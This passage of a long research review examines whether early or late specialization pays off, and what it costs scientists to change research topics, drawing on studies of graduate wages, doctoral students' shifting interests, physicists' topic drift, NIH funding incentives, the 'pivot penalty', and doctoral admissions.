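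He did find that people who switched fields caught up with those who did not, though they did not overtake them. Switchers earned 6–7% less in the first year, and the difference had disappeared by the sixth. The estimate of their faster wage growth narrowly misses statistical significance. Since switching was more common in England, this faster growth mostly benefited early specializers, which is nearly the reverse of the popular story.

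Malamud suggests several reasons why Scottish graduates might switch less yet earn no more. A better match may bring benefits other than pay, English graduates may correct a poor match by switching, or the loss of specific skills may roughly cancel out the gain from better matches. Another result supports the idea that Scottish graduates were better matched. Among graduates whose first job was related to their degree, Scots were 14 percentage points less likely to have moved to a different occupational field by the sixth year.

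*Labor market returns to college major specificity* (Leighton and Speer, 2020) found that in the United States, the most specific majors typically pay 5–6% more than average ones early in a career, and that general majors pay less at every age. This comparison doesn't test the timing of specialization, though, because a student can choose a specific major late.

### When students choose the timing themselves

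The pattern is reversed among American students, who have a lot of freedom over when to specialize. In *The Major Decision*, Bridet and Leighton (2015) used the transcripts of people who graduated in 1992–93 and records of their jobs ten years later. They counted students as specialized once courses in their eventual major passed a set share of their credits. In science, engineering and business, each year of delay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of working in a related field.

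They attribute this to selection. A student who is sure of her field has no reason to wait, so those who are still undecided in their third year are mostly people whose courses have given mixed signals. Students also settle for less certainty as time runs out. In one simulation with two fields, a student commits at the start only if she is at least 71% sure, but much later she will commit at 55%. Late specializers can therefore be wrong more often even though broad courses are informative. Malamud ran into the same problem when he compared universities within each country. Where more students changed subject, more graduates ended up in unrelated jobs.

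To separate learning from selection, Bridet and Leighton built a model of the student's decision and searched for the values that best reproduced the timing, jobs and wages in the data. Economists call this structural estimation, and it is only as good as the model. Their main estimates are:

- Broad courses are informative but noisy. With three possible fields, a third of a year of broad study points to the right one 39% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A full year tells students about as much as everything they learned before college.
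- Working in the best-suited field accounts for up to 20% of a well-matched worker's earnings.
- Education in a different field is worth 90% as much as education in the field where a person works.
- Changing fields has a one-time cost of about a year and a half's income.

They then simulated a rule that forces students to specialize after a third of a year.

| | Major in best-suited field | Change fields after college | Remain in the wrong field |
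|---|---|---|---|
| Students choose when to specialize | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Students must specialize early | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The rule raises the share of people in the wrong field by 7 percentage points. Three of those points come from worse choices of major. The other four come from people having built up more skill in the wrong field, which makes them less likely to correct their mistake. Bridet and Leighton put the loss at 1.5% of expected lifetime earnings in one part of their paper and about 3% of wages in another.

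In this simulation, then, switching falls while matches get worse. Malamud's inference avoids this problem because Scottish graduates switched less even though they had less skill to lose by switching. But the American estimates suggest that early specialization should reduce switching, whereas in Britain it seems to have increased it. Either the balance between skill and match quality differs between the two countries, or at least one of the models leaves out something important.

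The American estimates also depend heavily on the method, and they come from a draft that Bridet and Leighton call preliminary. When they fixed one value at a time or changed how they measured the fit to the data, the premium for a good match ranged from 15.5% to 24.5%, and the value of education in another field from 66% to 90%. The cost of changing fields ranged from less than a year's income to nearly nine years'. The main estimate of 90% is the highest value their search allowed. A version with 66% and a switching cost of almost seven years' income fits nearly as well, so the data can't show how much of the cost of moving is lost skill.

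Bordon and Fu (2013) estimated a model of college admissions in Chile, where students apply for a college and a major together, and used it to predict what would happen if students could choose the two separately. Bridet and Leighton report that Bordon and Fu found more flexible systems would make students better off, provided that the returns to specialized education are not too high. In Malamud's model, late specialization is likewise better only if match quality is valuable enough relative to specific skill.

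### Learning after the commitment

People learn some things about fit only after they have committed. Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, surveyed 854 science and engineering doctoral students at 39 American research universities early in their training and again three years later. The students rated how attractive they found an academic research career, leaving aside job availability. At the start, 80% were interested. Three years later, 55% of all the students were still interested, 25% had lost interest and 5% had gained it.

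Worse job prospects don't seem to explain why some students lost interest in an academic career. Their estimate of the chance of getting a faculty job fell from 49% to 29%, but it also fell from 49% to 34% among students who stayed interested. The groups differed much more in how they felt about the work. The share interested in basic research fell from 87% to 53% among those who lost interest in an academic career, while it stayed at 92% among the others. Students who stayed interested also came to rate their research ability more highly, while the others did not, although their publication counts had grown almost as much.

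This fits the idea that people have to do research to find out whether it suits them. But the students' tastes may have changed for other reasons, and students who have decided to leave academia may play down what they are giving up. The survey also covered only people who were still in their programs in the fourth or fifth year, so it missed anyone who had discovered a bad match and quit. *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience* describes a similar shift among people with neuroscience doctorates. Most participants said they had started out interested in research-focused academia. Those who later took other kinds of jobs said that by the end of the doctorate they had come to prefer the kind they now held. However, they were recalling their earlier interests, and may have misremembered them in ways that fit the careers they ended up in.

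### From undergraduate subjects to research topics

None of these studies observed people choosing between research topics. A neuroscientist who moved from vision to memory would not count as switching fields in Malamud's data, even under his most detailed classification, which has 42 fields. And a doctoral student could lose interest in becoming a professor while still loving her topic.

Students probably gain less from exploring topics within a subject than from exploring different subjects. Two topics in neuroscience have more in common than physics and law do, so a student who suits one topic is more likely to suit the other. A doctoral student has also had years of courses to learn what suits her, and Malamud notes that people who already have good information need a shorter period of experimentation. But coursework may be a poor guide to research, because a student can get excellent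 grades in biology without knowing how she will feel after six months of failed experiments.

An undergraduate can take a wide range of courses and still graduate on time, while a doctoral student who tries several topics may lose months of work on her thesis. But neighboring topics share many methods, so a doctoral student who chooses the wrong topic should lose less by switching than a graduate who changes fields.

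In Bridet and Leighton's simulation, more than half of the extra mismatch came from people who didn't correct their mistakes. A doctoral student who is unsure of her topic might therefore do well to choose one whose methods are useful elsewhere. She could then leave it more easily if it turned out badly, and she wouldn't have to delay her thesis to try other topics first.

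## How firmly does a doctoral topic hold a scientist?

Physicists often leave the problem they studied for their doctorate, but few move far from it. They may stay close because their first choice was right, so this doesn't show that the topic itself keeps them there.

### How far physicists drift

Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, compared the first eight papers of 14,715 physicists with their last eight. They took the papers from the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009, and used the journals' subject codes to sort them into 67 broad topics, such as superconductivity and nuclear structure. For each physicist they listed the share of her early work that fell under each topic, did the same for her late work, and calculated

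J = 1 − (early · late) ÷ (‖early‖ × ‖late‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. J is 0 if she worked on the same topics in the same proportions at the start and end of her record, and 1 if the two lists have no topic in common. Suppose she began with half her work on superconductivity and half on magnetism. J would be 0.29 if she ended with magnetism alone, and 0.5 if she ended with half on magnetism and half on surfaces.

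Most physicists had a low J. The number of physicists fell exponentially as J rose, so each equal increase in J cut the number by the same proportion. A few changed topics completely. The pattern was the same when Jia and colleagues used six or ten papers instead of eight.

They then altered the publication records to find out what produces this pattern:

- When they kept only the first paper on each combination of topics, moderate changes became the most common. Physicists normally change little because they publish repeatedly on a few core subjects.
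- When they replaced each combination of topics with a random one, most physicists appeared to have changed a great deal. In reality, a new subject is usually close to the old one.
- When they shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, large changes became rarer. In the true order, physicists tend to return to subjects they studied recently and to leave older ones behind, so small moves add up.

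The last result suggests that a physicist's recent work has a stronger hold on her than her doctorate does.

The sample misses some of the largest moves, because the study excludes anyone with fewer than 16 papers in these journals, and a physicist who took up biology would probably have published elsewhere. The topics are also so broad that a move from one problem in superconductivity to another may not count as a change.

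### Many problems within one field

Physicists change topics much more often when topics are defined more narrowly. Horlings and Gurney (2012), in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, studied 43 condensed-matter physicists, who work on the properties of solids and liquids. They grouped each physicist's papers by shared title words and references, and treated each group as a line of work. On average, a physicist pursued 11 lines over a career. About 41% of the lines lasted five years or less, and 26% lasted most or all of a career.

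| Career stage | Lines started | Lines ended |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Postdoctoral work | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Professorship | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Doctoral students mostly worked on one problem, probably suggested by a supervisor, that often had little connection with their later research. They did most of their exploring as postdocs. Professors worked on about four lines of research at a time and were the last-named author, usually the head of the group, on half of their papers. A professor can therefore enter a new area by hiring someone who knows it, while a new graduate has to learn it herself.

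Horlings and Gurney chose scientists who worked in condensed-matter physics, and most were accomplished and had long careers. So the study can't show how many people leave the field, or whether less successful scientists also move on from their doctoral problems.

### Keeping up with new ideas

Scientists also tend to rely on older ideas as they age. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) tracked about 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. The average age of the papers they cited rose by roughly one month per year, from eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. The Jerusalem Post reports the same rate for the version published in *Science* in 2026, which covers 12.5 million researchers.

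The average age of a scientist's references rises by only one month a year, which indicates a weak hold. If she cited exactly the same papers throughout her career, it would rise by twelve months a year. She evidently replaces most of her references, though not quite fast enough to keep their average age from rising.

Some of the increase may have nothing to do with individual careers. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that the average age of references has long been rising across science. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in different historical periods, but scientists grow older as the calendar advances, so a general trend can look like an effect of personal aging.

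The 2026 paper also claims that scientists do less "disruptive" work as they age, which would be a more worrying kind of hold. It counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its references. Larrègue and Gingras show that Iraq and Nigeria have the most disruptive science in the world by this definition, which is a good reason not to rely on the measure.

The two studies of careers have findings on research topics that seem to conflict but can both be true. Cui and colleagues found that scientists repeat more of their topics from one year to the next as they get older, until the share levels off. Horlings and Gurney found that physicists' new papers become less similar to their recent ones during the first twenty years of their careers. For example, a professor with four steady lines of work repeats all four topics every year, but each of her papers resembles only about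 a quarter of the previous year's.

### The price of a change in direction

Another way to measure the hold is to ask how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. The economist Kyle Myers did this with data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves but also issues calls for applications on particular topics. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), he looked at how a scientist's chance of pursuing one of these calls depends on the money offered and on how similar the call is to her past work. If she is equally likely to pursue a call far from her past work and a less generous one close to it, the difference in money shows how much the distance matters to her. His model also accounts for scientists considering who else will apply.

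According to the abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The draft calls a change of this size "qualitatively small." LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an account of the same research, puts the price of a 30% change in direction at roughly $4 million in expected funding, more than common NIH grants award. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so an $8 million grant with a one-in-two chance of success counts as $4 million. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), still concludes that switching costs in science are large.

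These figures don't mean that a scientist would lose $1 million a year by changing topic. Grant money pays for research and mostly can't be spent on oneself, so a scientist may need a lot of it to make up for a small personal sacrifice. The calls are also unusual. Myers notes in an appendix that NIH often uses them for neglected areas, which scientists may have had good reasons to avoid. And he studied people who compete for NIH grants, most of whom have more to leave behind than a new graduate does.

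### What first jobs use from the dissertation

For people who leave academia, the doctoral topic only slightly influences which industry they work in. Jiang, Staudt and Weinberg (2023), in *A Tale of Two Fields?*, linked 12,450 people with doctorates from American research universities to their dissertations and tax records. They compared the wording of each dissertation with recent patents, then averaged the results by the industry of the patents' owners. This relevance score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an industry's inventions more closely resemble the dissertation.

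About 47% of the graduates went straight into jobs outside universities, including jobs in government and companies. The table gives the average relevance score of the industries they joined, for the four highest and three lowest of the 11 fields.

| Field | Relevance score | Share taking jobs outside universities |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.281 | 67% |
| Physics | 0.227 | 46% |
| Chemistry | 0.211 | 52% |
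| Mathematics | 0.210 | 38% |
| Communication and information sciences | 0.167 | 25% |
| Social sciences | 0.166 | 23% |
| Agriculture | 0.154 | 38% |

The scores only rank the fields, so a score of 0.281 doesn't mean that engineers use 28% of what they learned. The scores probably understate how much social scientists use, because social science rarely leads to patents. Patents also don't capture transferable skills. A physicist who goes to work on Wall Street may use her mathematics every day in an industry where her dissertation is irrelevant.

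With 1,331 narrowly defined industries, a graduate's chance of joining any particular one is about 0.075%. Jiang and colleagues found that a one standard deviation increase in an industry's relevance to the graduate's doctoral topic was associated with a 0.012 percentage point higher chance of joining it. That is a 16% increase over the baseline, though the chance remains below 0.1%. Three years after graduation the association had grown to 22%, whereas it should have shrunk if people gradually drifted away from their doctoral subjects. Either those in relevant industries were more likely to stay there, or others moved toward relevant industries later.

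Pay was also slightly higher in more relevant industries, by 3.4% at first and 5% after three years for each standard deviation of relevance. Jiang and colleagues warn against reading these results as causal. Students may write dissertations to prepare for jobs they already want, and graduates who find closely matched jobs may be more capable in other ways.

### Why a scientist might stay

A scientist's career is path-dependent if her starting point affects where she ends up, even after accounting for her abilities and tastes. Horlings and Gurney write that scientists accumulate expertise, reputation, networks and resources in one area, which makes it harder to leave. Equipment and funding are worth considering separately, since a scientist can have either without the other.

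Skills specific to a topic tend to keep a scientist in it because she is more productive where she has practiced. The pay results above fit this, and they suggest the loss is modest for people who leave academia. Skill should hold people more firmly in fields where methods last. Cui and colleagues found that the age of the works scientists cite rises fastest over a career in mathematics, and suggest this is because methods of proof change so little.

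Once a scientist has the equipment and data for one topic, another paper on it is cheaper than a first paper on a new topic. A biologist who has bred a colony of mice or followed a group of patients for ten years can answer further questions with them at little extra cost. But equipment and data often tie a scientist to a method rather than a topic. For example, some of the physicists Horlings and Gurney studied worked at laboratories with very powerful magnets, which they could use to test many different materials.

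Networks matter because a scientist who changes topic has to find new collaborators and new peers who can judge her work. In the data from Cui and colleagues, scientists who changed institutions or worked with younger coauthors cited newer papers than those who didn't. Their new colleagues may have introduced them to new ideas, or scientists who already liked new ideas may have been more likely to seek out new colleagues.

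A reputation brings invitations and students, mostly for work on the topic that earned it. James Evans, one of the researchers on the aging study, compares famous scientists to aging musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. He says in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that well-known scholars are "pushed to return to the work that made them well-known." Scientists whose most cited paper came in their first five years shifted toward older references faster than those whose most cited paper came after twenty years.

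Funding can hold a scientist to her topic if she needs a steady stream of papers to win the next grant, because changing topics interrupts it. A longer grant may not give a young scientist much freedom until she has a secure job. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered a representative sample of academic researchers hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on researchers without tenure.

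### Telling path dependence from taste

Nearly all of this evidence would look much the same if scientists stayed with their topics simply because they liked them. Early success, for example, gives a scientist a reputation to protect, but it is also a sign that she is well suited to her topic, and either would make her likely to stay.

Random assignment could separate the two explanations. Suppose a department assigned students to topic A or topic B by lottery, and ten years later 70% of those who had started in A were working on A, compared with 40% of those who had started in B. The two groups would have had the same tastes and abilities on average, so the 30-point difference would be the effect of the starting topic. If 70% of both groups were working on A, the starting topic would have had no lasting effect. Because 70% of the students who started in A stay in both cases, their retention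 rate alone can't show whether the starting topic mattered.

None of the career studies has a comparison like this. Jia and colleagues even reproduced their distribution without assuming any preferences. In their model, a scientist walks along a beach, stepping left or right at random, and picks up a shell for each paper. Neighboring stretches of beach share most of their topics. She has no favorite spot and nothing pulls her back, but she usually ends up near where she started because her steps are short. So we can't tell from the real distribution whether physicists stay close because they like their topics, because leaving is hard, or because the next idea tends to come from the last one.

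Myers's estimate shows how reluctant scientists are to change topics, but not why. The extra money could cover retraining and new equipment, or it could compensate a scientist for giving up work she prefers. One way to tell would be to see how much she would need to move back after switching. If switching costs were the whole explanation, she would need a similar sum, but if she still preferred her old topic, she might return for much less.

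The survey by Myers and Tham comes closest to isolating a single mechanism. They assigned grant lengths at random, so differences in taste can't explain why longer grants changed tenured professors' answers. But they didn't assign tenure at random, and respondents were only saying what they would do.

The finding that doctoral problems often had little to do with later work also hints that a doctoral topic's hold is not strong. If supervisors largely chose those problems, the students' own tastes would have mattered less than usual, and a strong hold should still have kept many students on them. But students choose their supervisors, partly for their topics, so the problems were far from assigned at random.

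None of these studies compares the text of a thesis with its author's later research. Jiang and colleagues start with the dissertation but track which industry its author enters, while Horlings and Gurney identify the doctoral topic from papers published at the time. A better test would compare theses with later papers for students whose topics depended on something close to chance, such as which of two similar supervisors had money for a student that year.

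## What does it cost an established scientist to change topic?

The further a paper is from its author's recent work, the less likely it is to become a hit. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found this pattern in tens of millions of papers and called it the pivot penalty. This penalty may help explain why the scientists in Myers's study needed so much grant money to change direction. But Hill and colleagues measured it one paper at a time, so their results don't show what a scientist gains or loses by moving to a new topic and staying there.

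### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues judge distance by the journals a scientist cites. They count the references to each journal in her new paper and in her papers from the previous three years. Pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts, the formula that Jia and colleagues applied to physicists' topics. Suppose a chemist's recent papers contain 30 references to journal A and 40 to journal B, and her new paper has 12 to B and 5 to journal C, which the recent papers did not cite. Only B is in both lists, so their dot product is 40 × 12 = 480. As vectors, the lists have lengths √(30² + 40²) = 50 and √(12² + 5²) = 13, so the pivot size is 1 − 480/(50 × 13), or 0.26. It would be 0.69 if she had cited B five times and C twelve times, and 1 if she had cited only C.

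A researcher who had modeled patterns of crime, for example, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic. Another, who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines, scored 0.51 for a paper on a COVID-19 vaccine. A third, who had already studied a related coronavirus, scored 0.18 for a paper on COVID-19.

A fairly high pivot size doesn't always mean a change of topic. Papers have an average pivot size of about 0.5 when scientists stay within the same broad field and about 0.7 when they enter a new one, so a lot of the variation comes from ordinary differences between reference lists.

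### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into twenty equal groups by pivot size. In the group with the smallest pivots, 7.4% of papers were hits, compared with 2.2% in the group with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots also ranked higher on average for citations in their field and year, at the 58th percentile compared with the 36th for papers with the largest.

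These figures leave out papers that never got published. Hill and colleagues therefore followed 1.07 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots later came out as published articles, but only two-thirds of those with the largest did. Counting the unpublished ones as misses would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to about 1.5%. (Hill and colleagues write that it would fall by about two-thirds, but their own formula gives a fall of one-third.)

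Part of the gap exists because different scientists write the small-pivot and large-pivot papers. When each scientist's papers are compared with her own norm, the gap is 3.9 percentage points instead of 5.2. Her papers with the smallest pivots were hits 2.1 points more often than her norm, and those with the largest were hits 1.8 points less often. The within-person comparison made more difference in a narrower sample, from 2005 to 2010, where it reduced the predicted loss from a full pivot (a rise in pivot size from 0 to 1) from 7.5 points to 4.1.

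The largest estimates should therefore be adjusted downward. In a comparison across all papers, Hill and colleagues found that a switch to a new broad field was associated with a hit rate about 2 percentage points lower, a 40% drop. If a full pivot lowers the hit rate by 4.1 points, a switch that raises pivot size by 0.2 lowers it by about 0.8 of a point, a 16% drop.

The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in most fields it has become steeper over time. The ten exceptions are small fields, and the three largest of them are branches of computer science, such as distributed computing. The measure works less well there because the database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist who cites the same conference every year can seem to be changing topic when she isn't. The larger branches of computer science show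 the penalty.

### Possible explanations

A scientist who changes topic might write papers that are just as good, but for readers who don't know her work. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same scientist published in the same journal, and so for roughly the same readers. In this comparison, the penalty for a full pivot was 3.1 points instead of 4.1, or about 26% smaller. Readership and journal prestige seem to explain some of the penalty but not most of it.

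This test could understate the penalty, because an outsider may need a better paper than an insider to get into the same journal. It could also overstate the penalty, because a general journal has readers in many fields, so two papers in it may still have quite different audiences.

Beginners also suffer a penalty for changing topic, so it probably doesn't come mainly from giving up skills and contacts built over decades. The penalty for a full pivot was 5.0 points among scientists in their first three years of publishing, 3.7 among those with four to nine years' experience and 3.1 among those with ten or more. The penalty is clear in all three groups, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. To make the groups comparable, Hill and colleagues included only people with exactly five papers in the previous three years, so the beginners were unusually productive. *The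 Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* reports a penalty even earlier, at admission to the doctorate.

Large pivots are rare among highly cited papers and rarer still among the most cited. Hill and colleagues compared the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots and the tenth with the largest. The small-pivot papers were about three times as likely to be among the 10% most cited, and about seven times as likely to be among the top 0.1%. This is evidence against the idea that distant work is a gamble that usually fails but occasionally produces something exceptional, since large pivots should then be more common among the most cited papers.

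Scientists might also resist novelty. Hill and colleagues measured novelty by how much more or less often pairs of journals appear in the same reference list than they would by chance. Earlier research had found that high-impact papers tend to combine mostly conventional pairs with a few unusual ones. Papers with large pivots have the unusual pairs but lack the conventional ones, as one might expect from someone who doesn't yet know which ideas in a field usually go together.

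This describes distant work well but explains little of the penalty. When Hill and colleagues controlled for novelty and conventionality, the predicted loss from a full pivot fell only from 10.1 to 9.8 points among papers of middling conventionality. Novelty itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since papers with more unusual pairs were hits slightly more often than others with the same pivot size.

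Bringing in help doesn't remove the penalty either. Hill and colleagues found it in large and small teams, with and without new coauthors, and in papers with and without grant support. Unfamiliarity with the new subject remains a plausible cause, although none of these tests measures it directly.

### When a retraction pushes scientists to move

A within-person comparison can't rule out that scientists pivot because their old topic has stopped yielding results. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that push scientists away from a topic whether or not they wanted to leave, such as the retraction of a paper they had been building on.

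They started with 13,455 retracted papers and identified 164,988 scientists who had cited one of them before its retraction, leaving out the papers' own authors. They also chose 162,793 scientists with similar publication records who had cited other papers from the same journals and years. They then compared the two groups using a difference-in-differences design.

They repeated the exercise with scientists who had cited a retracted paper more than once, and on a small scale in psychology, where a large project had tried to replicate 100 studies from 2008 and failed with 64. The affected group in psychology was 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of those 64.

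| | Cited a retracted paper at least once | Cited it more than once | Cited a failed psychology study repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in pivot size | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Fall in hit rate (points) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Implied loss from a full pivot (points) | 16.4 | 19.1 | 111.7 |

The last row is the fall in hit rate divided by the rise in pivot size. For the first group, 0.004/0.025 gives 0.16, or 16 points, and Hill and colleagues get 16.4 from the unrounded data. This calculation is valid only if the retraction harms a scientist's later impact solely by making her pivot.

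That assumption looks doubtful. A loss of 16.4 points is more than twice the 7.5 points in the comparison of all papers and four times the 4.1 points in the within-person comparison. The margin of error is about 5 points, too small for chance to explain the difference. Even the papers with the smallest pivots are hits 7.4% of the time, so their hit rate can't fall by 16 points. The psychology figure is impossible too, but its margin of error is so wide that it is weak evidence.

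A retraction can easily do harm in other ways. A scientist may have to throw away a year's work that depended on the false result, and readers may lose interest in the whole area, including her papers still on the old topic. If a full pivot really lowers the hit rate by between 4.1 and 7.5 points, a rise of 0.025 in pivot size would lower it by only 0.1 to 0.2 of a point. At least half of the 0.4-point fall would have to come from something else.

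The steep slope has two other possible explanations. Scientists probably choose to move when they have a good idea for the new topic, so forced moves may reduce impact more than voluntary ones. And because reference lists are an imprecise measure of what someone is working on, ordinary comparisons may understate the true penalty. The retraction data can't separate these explanations, but they do show that scientists who had built on later-retracted work moved slightly and then had less impact than similar scientists, which is hard to attribute to a difference in talent.

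### The rush to COVID-19

The pandemic attracted scientists to a new topic rather than forcing them to leave an old one. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 published in 2020. The papers were too recent to judge by citations, so the researchers rated each one by its journal, using the share of that journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits.

They also took 6,406 scientists who began publishing in 2005 and wrote about COVID-19, and matched them with 6,406 others who had started in the same year, worked in the same field and published about as much. In a separate analysis, they compared COVID-19 papers with other papers that the same people published in 2020.

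In most fields, scientists who worked on COVID-19 had a better record of impact than their colleagues, and their papers had on average 1.5 more coauthors than was normal for the field. The pivot penalty remained substantial after Hill and colleagues controlled for these advantages, as well as for career age, new collaborators and funding.

However, larger pivots were associated with worse journals in only 59.5% of fields for papers on COVID-19, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Some fields had few COVID-19 papers, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Editors may also have been more willing to publish outsiders on such a popular subject. These were scientists' first papers on a new virus, written in a hurry, and their second or third might have done better.

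### Physicists who moved and gained

The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, published an evaluation of the working paper, which had first appeared as *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (2021). According to Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, the evaluator praised the paper's data and broad applicability but was concerned that it measured distance using journals instead of fields and had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also raised the concern that the timing of rewards or changes in journal preferences might explain the pattern.

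In the supplement to the published paper, Hill and colleagues addressed the first concern by recalculating pivot size with 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals, and they still found a penalty. They also found similar results whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition of a paper is probably not the cause. But they did not test whether a pivot is rewarded later through other papers.

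Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, come closer to doing so, and their result seems to contradict the pivot penalty. They used roughly the same data on physicists as Jia and colleagues, and the same measure of topic change, J, which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete one. They compared the impact of each physicist's last eight papers with that of her first eight, measured by citations in the first two years after publication, relative to other papers of the same year. Physicists who changed direction more were more likely to have increased their impact. This was still true when Yu and colleagues adjusted for how often papers in each field are cited, so moves to more highly cited fields don't explain it.

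They call the correlation of 0.78 strong, but they calculated it by grouping physicists with similar values of J and correlating J with the share of each group whose impact had risen. Averaging over a group removes most of the differences between its members. Among individual physicists, the correlation between J and whether impact rose was only 0.06, so knowing how far a physicist moved would hardly help predict whether her impact had increased.

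Survivorship bias may explain even this weak relationship. Because the sample again includes only scientists with at least 16 papers, it leaves out anyone who changed topic and then failed to publish, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The same problem affects their finding that physicists who changed direction published no more slowly than before. Also, someone whose early papers attracted little attention has more reason to change direction and more room to improve.

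Even without these problems, the two studies could disagree, because they measure different things. Suppose a physicist publishes two papers a year, eight on topic A and then eight on topic B, and the two topics cite entirely different journals. Her J is 1. Her first paper on B has a pivot size of 1, but each later one is compared with a three-year record that contains more and more of B:

| Paper on topic B | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th and 8th |
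|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot size | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 |

After three years, her work on B no longer counts as a pivot. If her later papers on B do well, they count as evidence for staying close to one's recent work, although she could not have written them without switching to B.

Yu and colleagues compare J with a different measure using the example of a physicist who alternates between A and B throughout her career. Her J is 0 because her early and late papers cover the same topics in the same proportions. But after her first three years of publishing, each new paper has a pivot size of 0.29, close to the average of 0.35 for the other physicist's eight papers on B. The two careers therefore have similar pivot sizes, although they are at opposite ends of the J scale.

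### The cost of a lasting move

The same example gives a rough estimate of what the physicist might lose by moving permanently. The pivot sizes in the table add up to 2.77. If a full pivot lowers a paper's chance of being a hit by 4.1 percentage points, she would expect about 0.11 fewer hit papers in total (2.77 × 0.041). At an ordinary hit rate of 5%, that is what she would expect from a little over two papers, or about a year's work.

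Whether she recovers this loss depends on how much better topic B is for her. The table below shows how long recovery would take if B permanently raised her chance of a hit by 1 or 3 percentage points per paper.

| Loss from a full pivot | Hit papers lost by moving | Years to recover at +1 point | Years to recover at +3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 points (same scientist) | 0.11 | 6 | 2 |
| 7.5 points (all papers) | 0.21 | 10 | 3 |
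| 16.4 points (retractions) | 0.46 | 23 | 8 |

If the within-person estimate is right, a scientist who moves to even a slightly better topic makes up for the loss well within a career. If the retraction estimate is right, though it is probably too high, the scientist would need either a much better topic or a very long time to make up for the loss.

This calculation assumes that the penalty depends only on pivot size and fades as the new topic fills her recent record. It also compares her with someone whose papers never depart from their usual journals. Most scientists' papers do, so the extra loss from moving may be smaller. On the other hand, the calculation compares only published papers, so it leaves out any months she spends retraining without publishing.

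To find out what scientists gain or lose by moving to a new topic for good, researchers would have to follow them from the moment they try to move, including those who then fail, and compare them with similar scientists who stayed.

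## Is changing direction cheaper at the start of a career?

A young scientist who changes direction loses fewer specialized skills than a professor would and has more years to work on a better topic. But she also has no reputation and few ways to show that she can do the new work, so the move itself may be no easier for her. Studies of doctoral applicants, trainees and postdocs suggest that small moves are often harmless or helpful, while moves between fields bring a modest disadvantage even at the start of a career.

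### Applying to a doctorate in another field

Many scientists first change direction between their last degree and their doctorate. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang and colleagues analyzed 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at one large American university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's most recent degree was in a different field from the program. The fields are fairly narrow, so biology and genetics count as separate fields.

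The main measure of distance between two fields compares how often their abstracts use 20,000 common words. It is 0 for identical fields and could in theory reach 1. A move from computer hardware to theoretical computer science scores 0.07, one from physics to astronomy 0.32, and one from psychology to neuroscience 0.64. The average pivot scores 0.305, about the same as the move from physics to astronomy.

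A pivot of that size lowered the chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a base of 15.0%. This estimate compares people who applied to the same program in the same year and adjusts for grades, test scores, research experience and other background. The margin of error puts the drop between about 0.2 and 1.4 points. Using the other two measures of a pivot, the drop is 0.87 and 1.09 points. This is a small penalty, about the same as having a GPA 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. If a student applied to ten such programs that decided independently, a pivot would lower her chance of at least one offer from 80% to 78%.

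Longer pivots did not reduce applicants' chances of admission more than shorter ones in the simplest comparison, which adjusts only for program and year. Applicants whose pivots were shorter than average were 1.4 points less likely to get in than those who stayed in their field, and applicants with longer pivots were 1.2 points less likely. Committees may care more about whether an applicant comes from another field than about how distant that field is. People who attempt a long move may also prepare more thoroughly.

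A letter of recommendation from someone in the target field might help. The average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 1.07 points among applicants without such a letter and by 0.27 points among those with one. The difference is not statistically significant on the main measure, but it is on the other two. Even if it is real, the letter may not be the cause. A physicist who can get a letter from a biologist has probably already worked in a biology laboratory, so an applicant who merely found a willing biologist might gain much less.

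### Pivoters who enroll

Among students who enrolled, the average pivot was associated with a 10.7% lower rate of graduating at any given time. If 80% of the students who stayed in their field had graduated by a certain year, about 76% of those who pivoted would have. The 10.7% estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 1% to 19%, and doesn't distinguish well between finishing late and never finishing.

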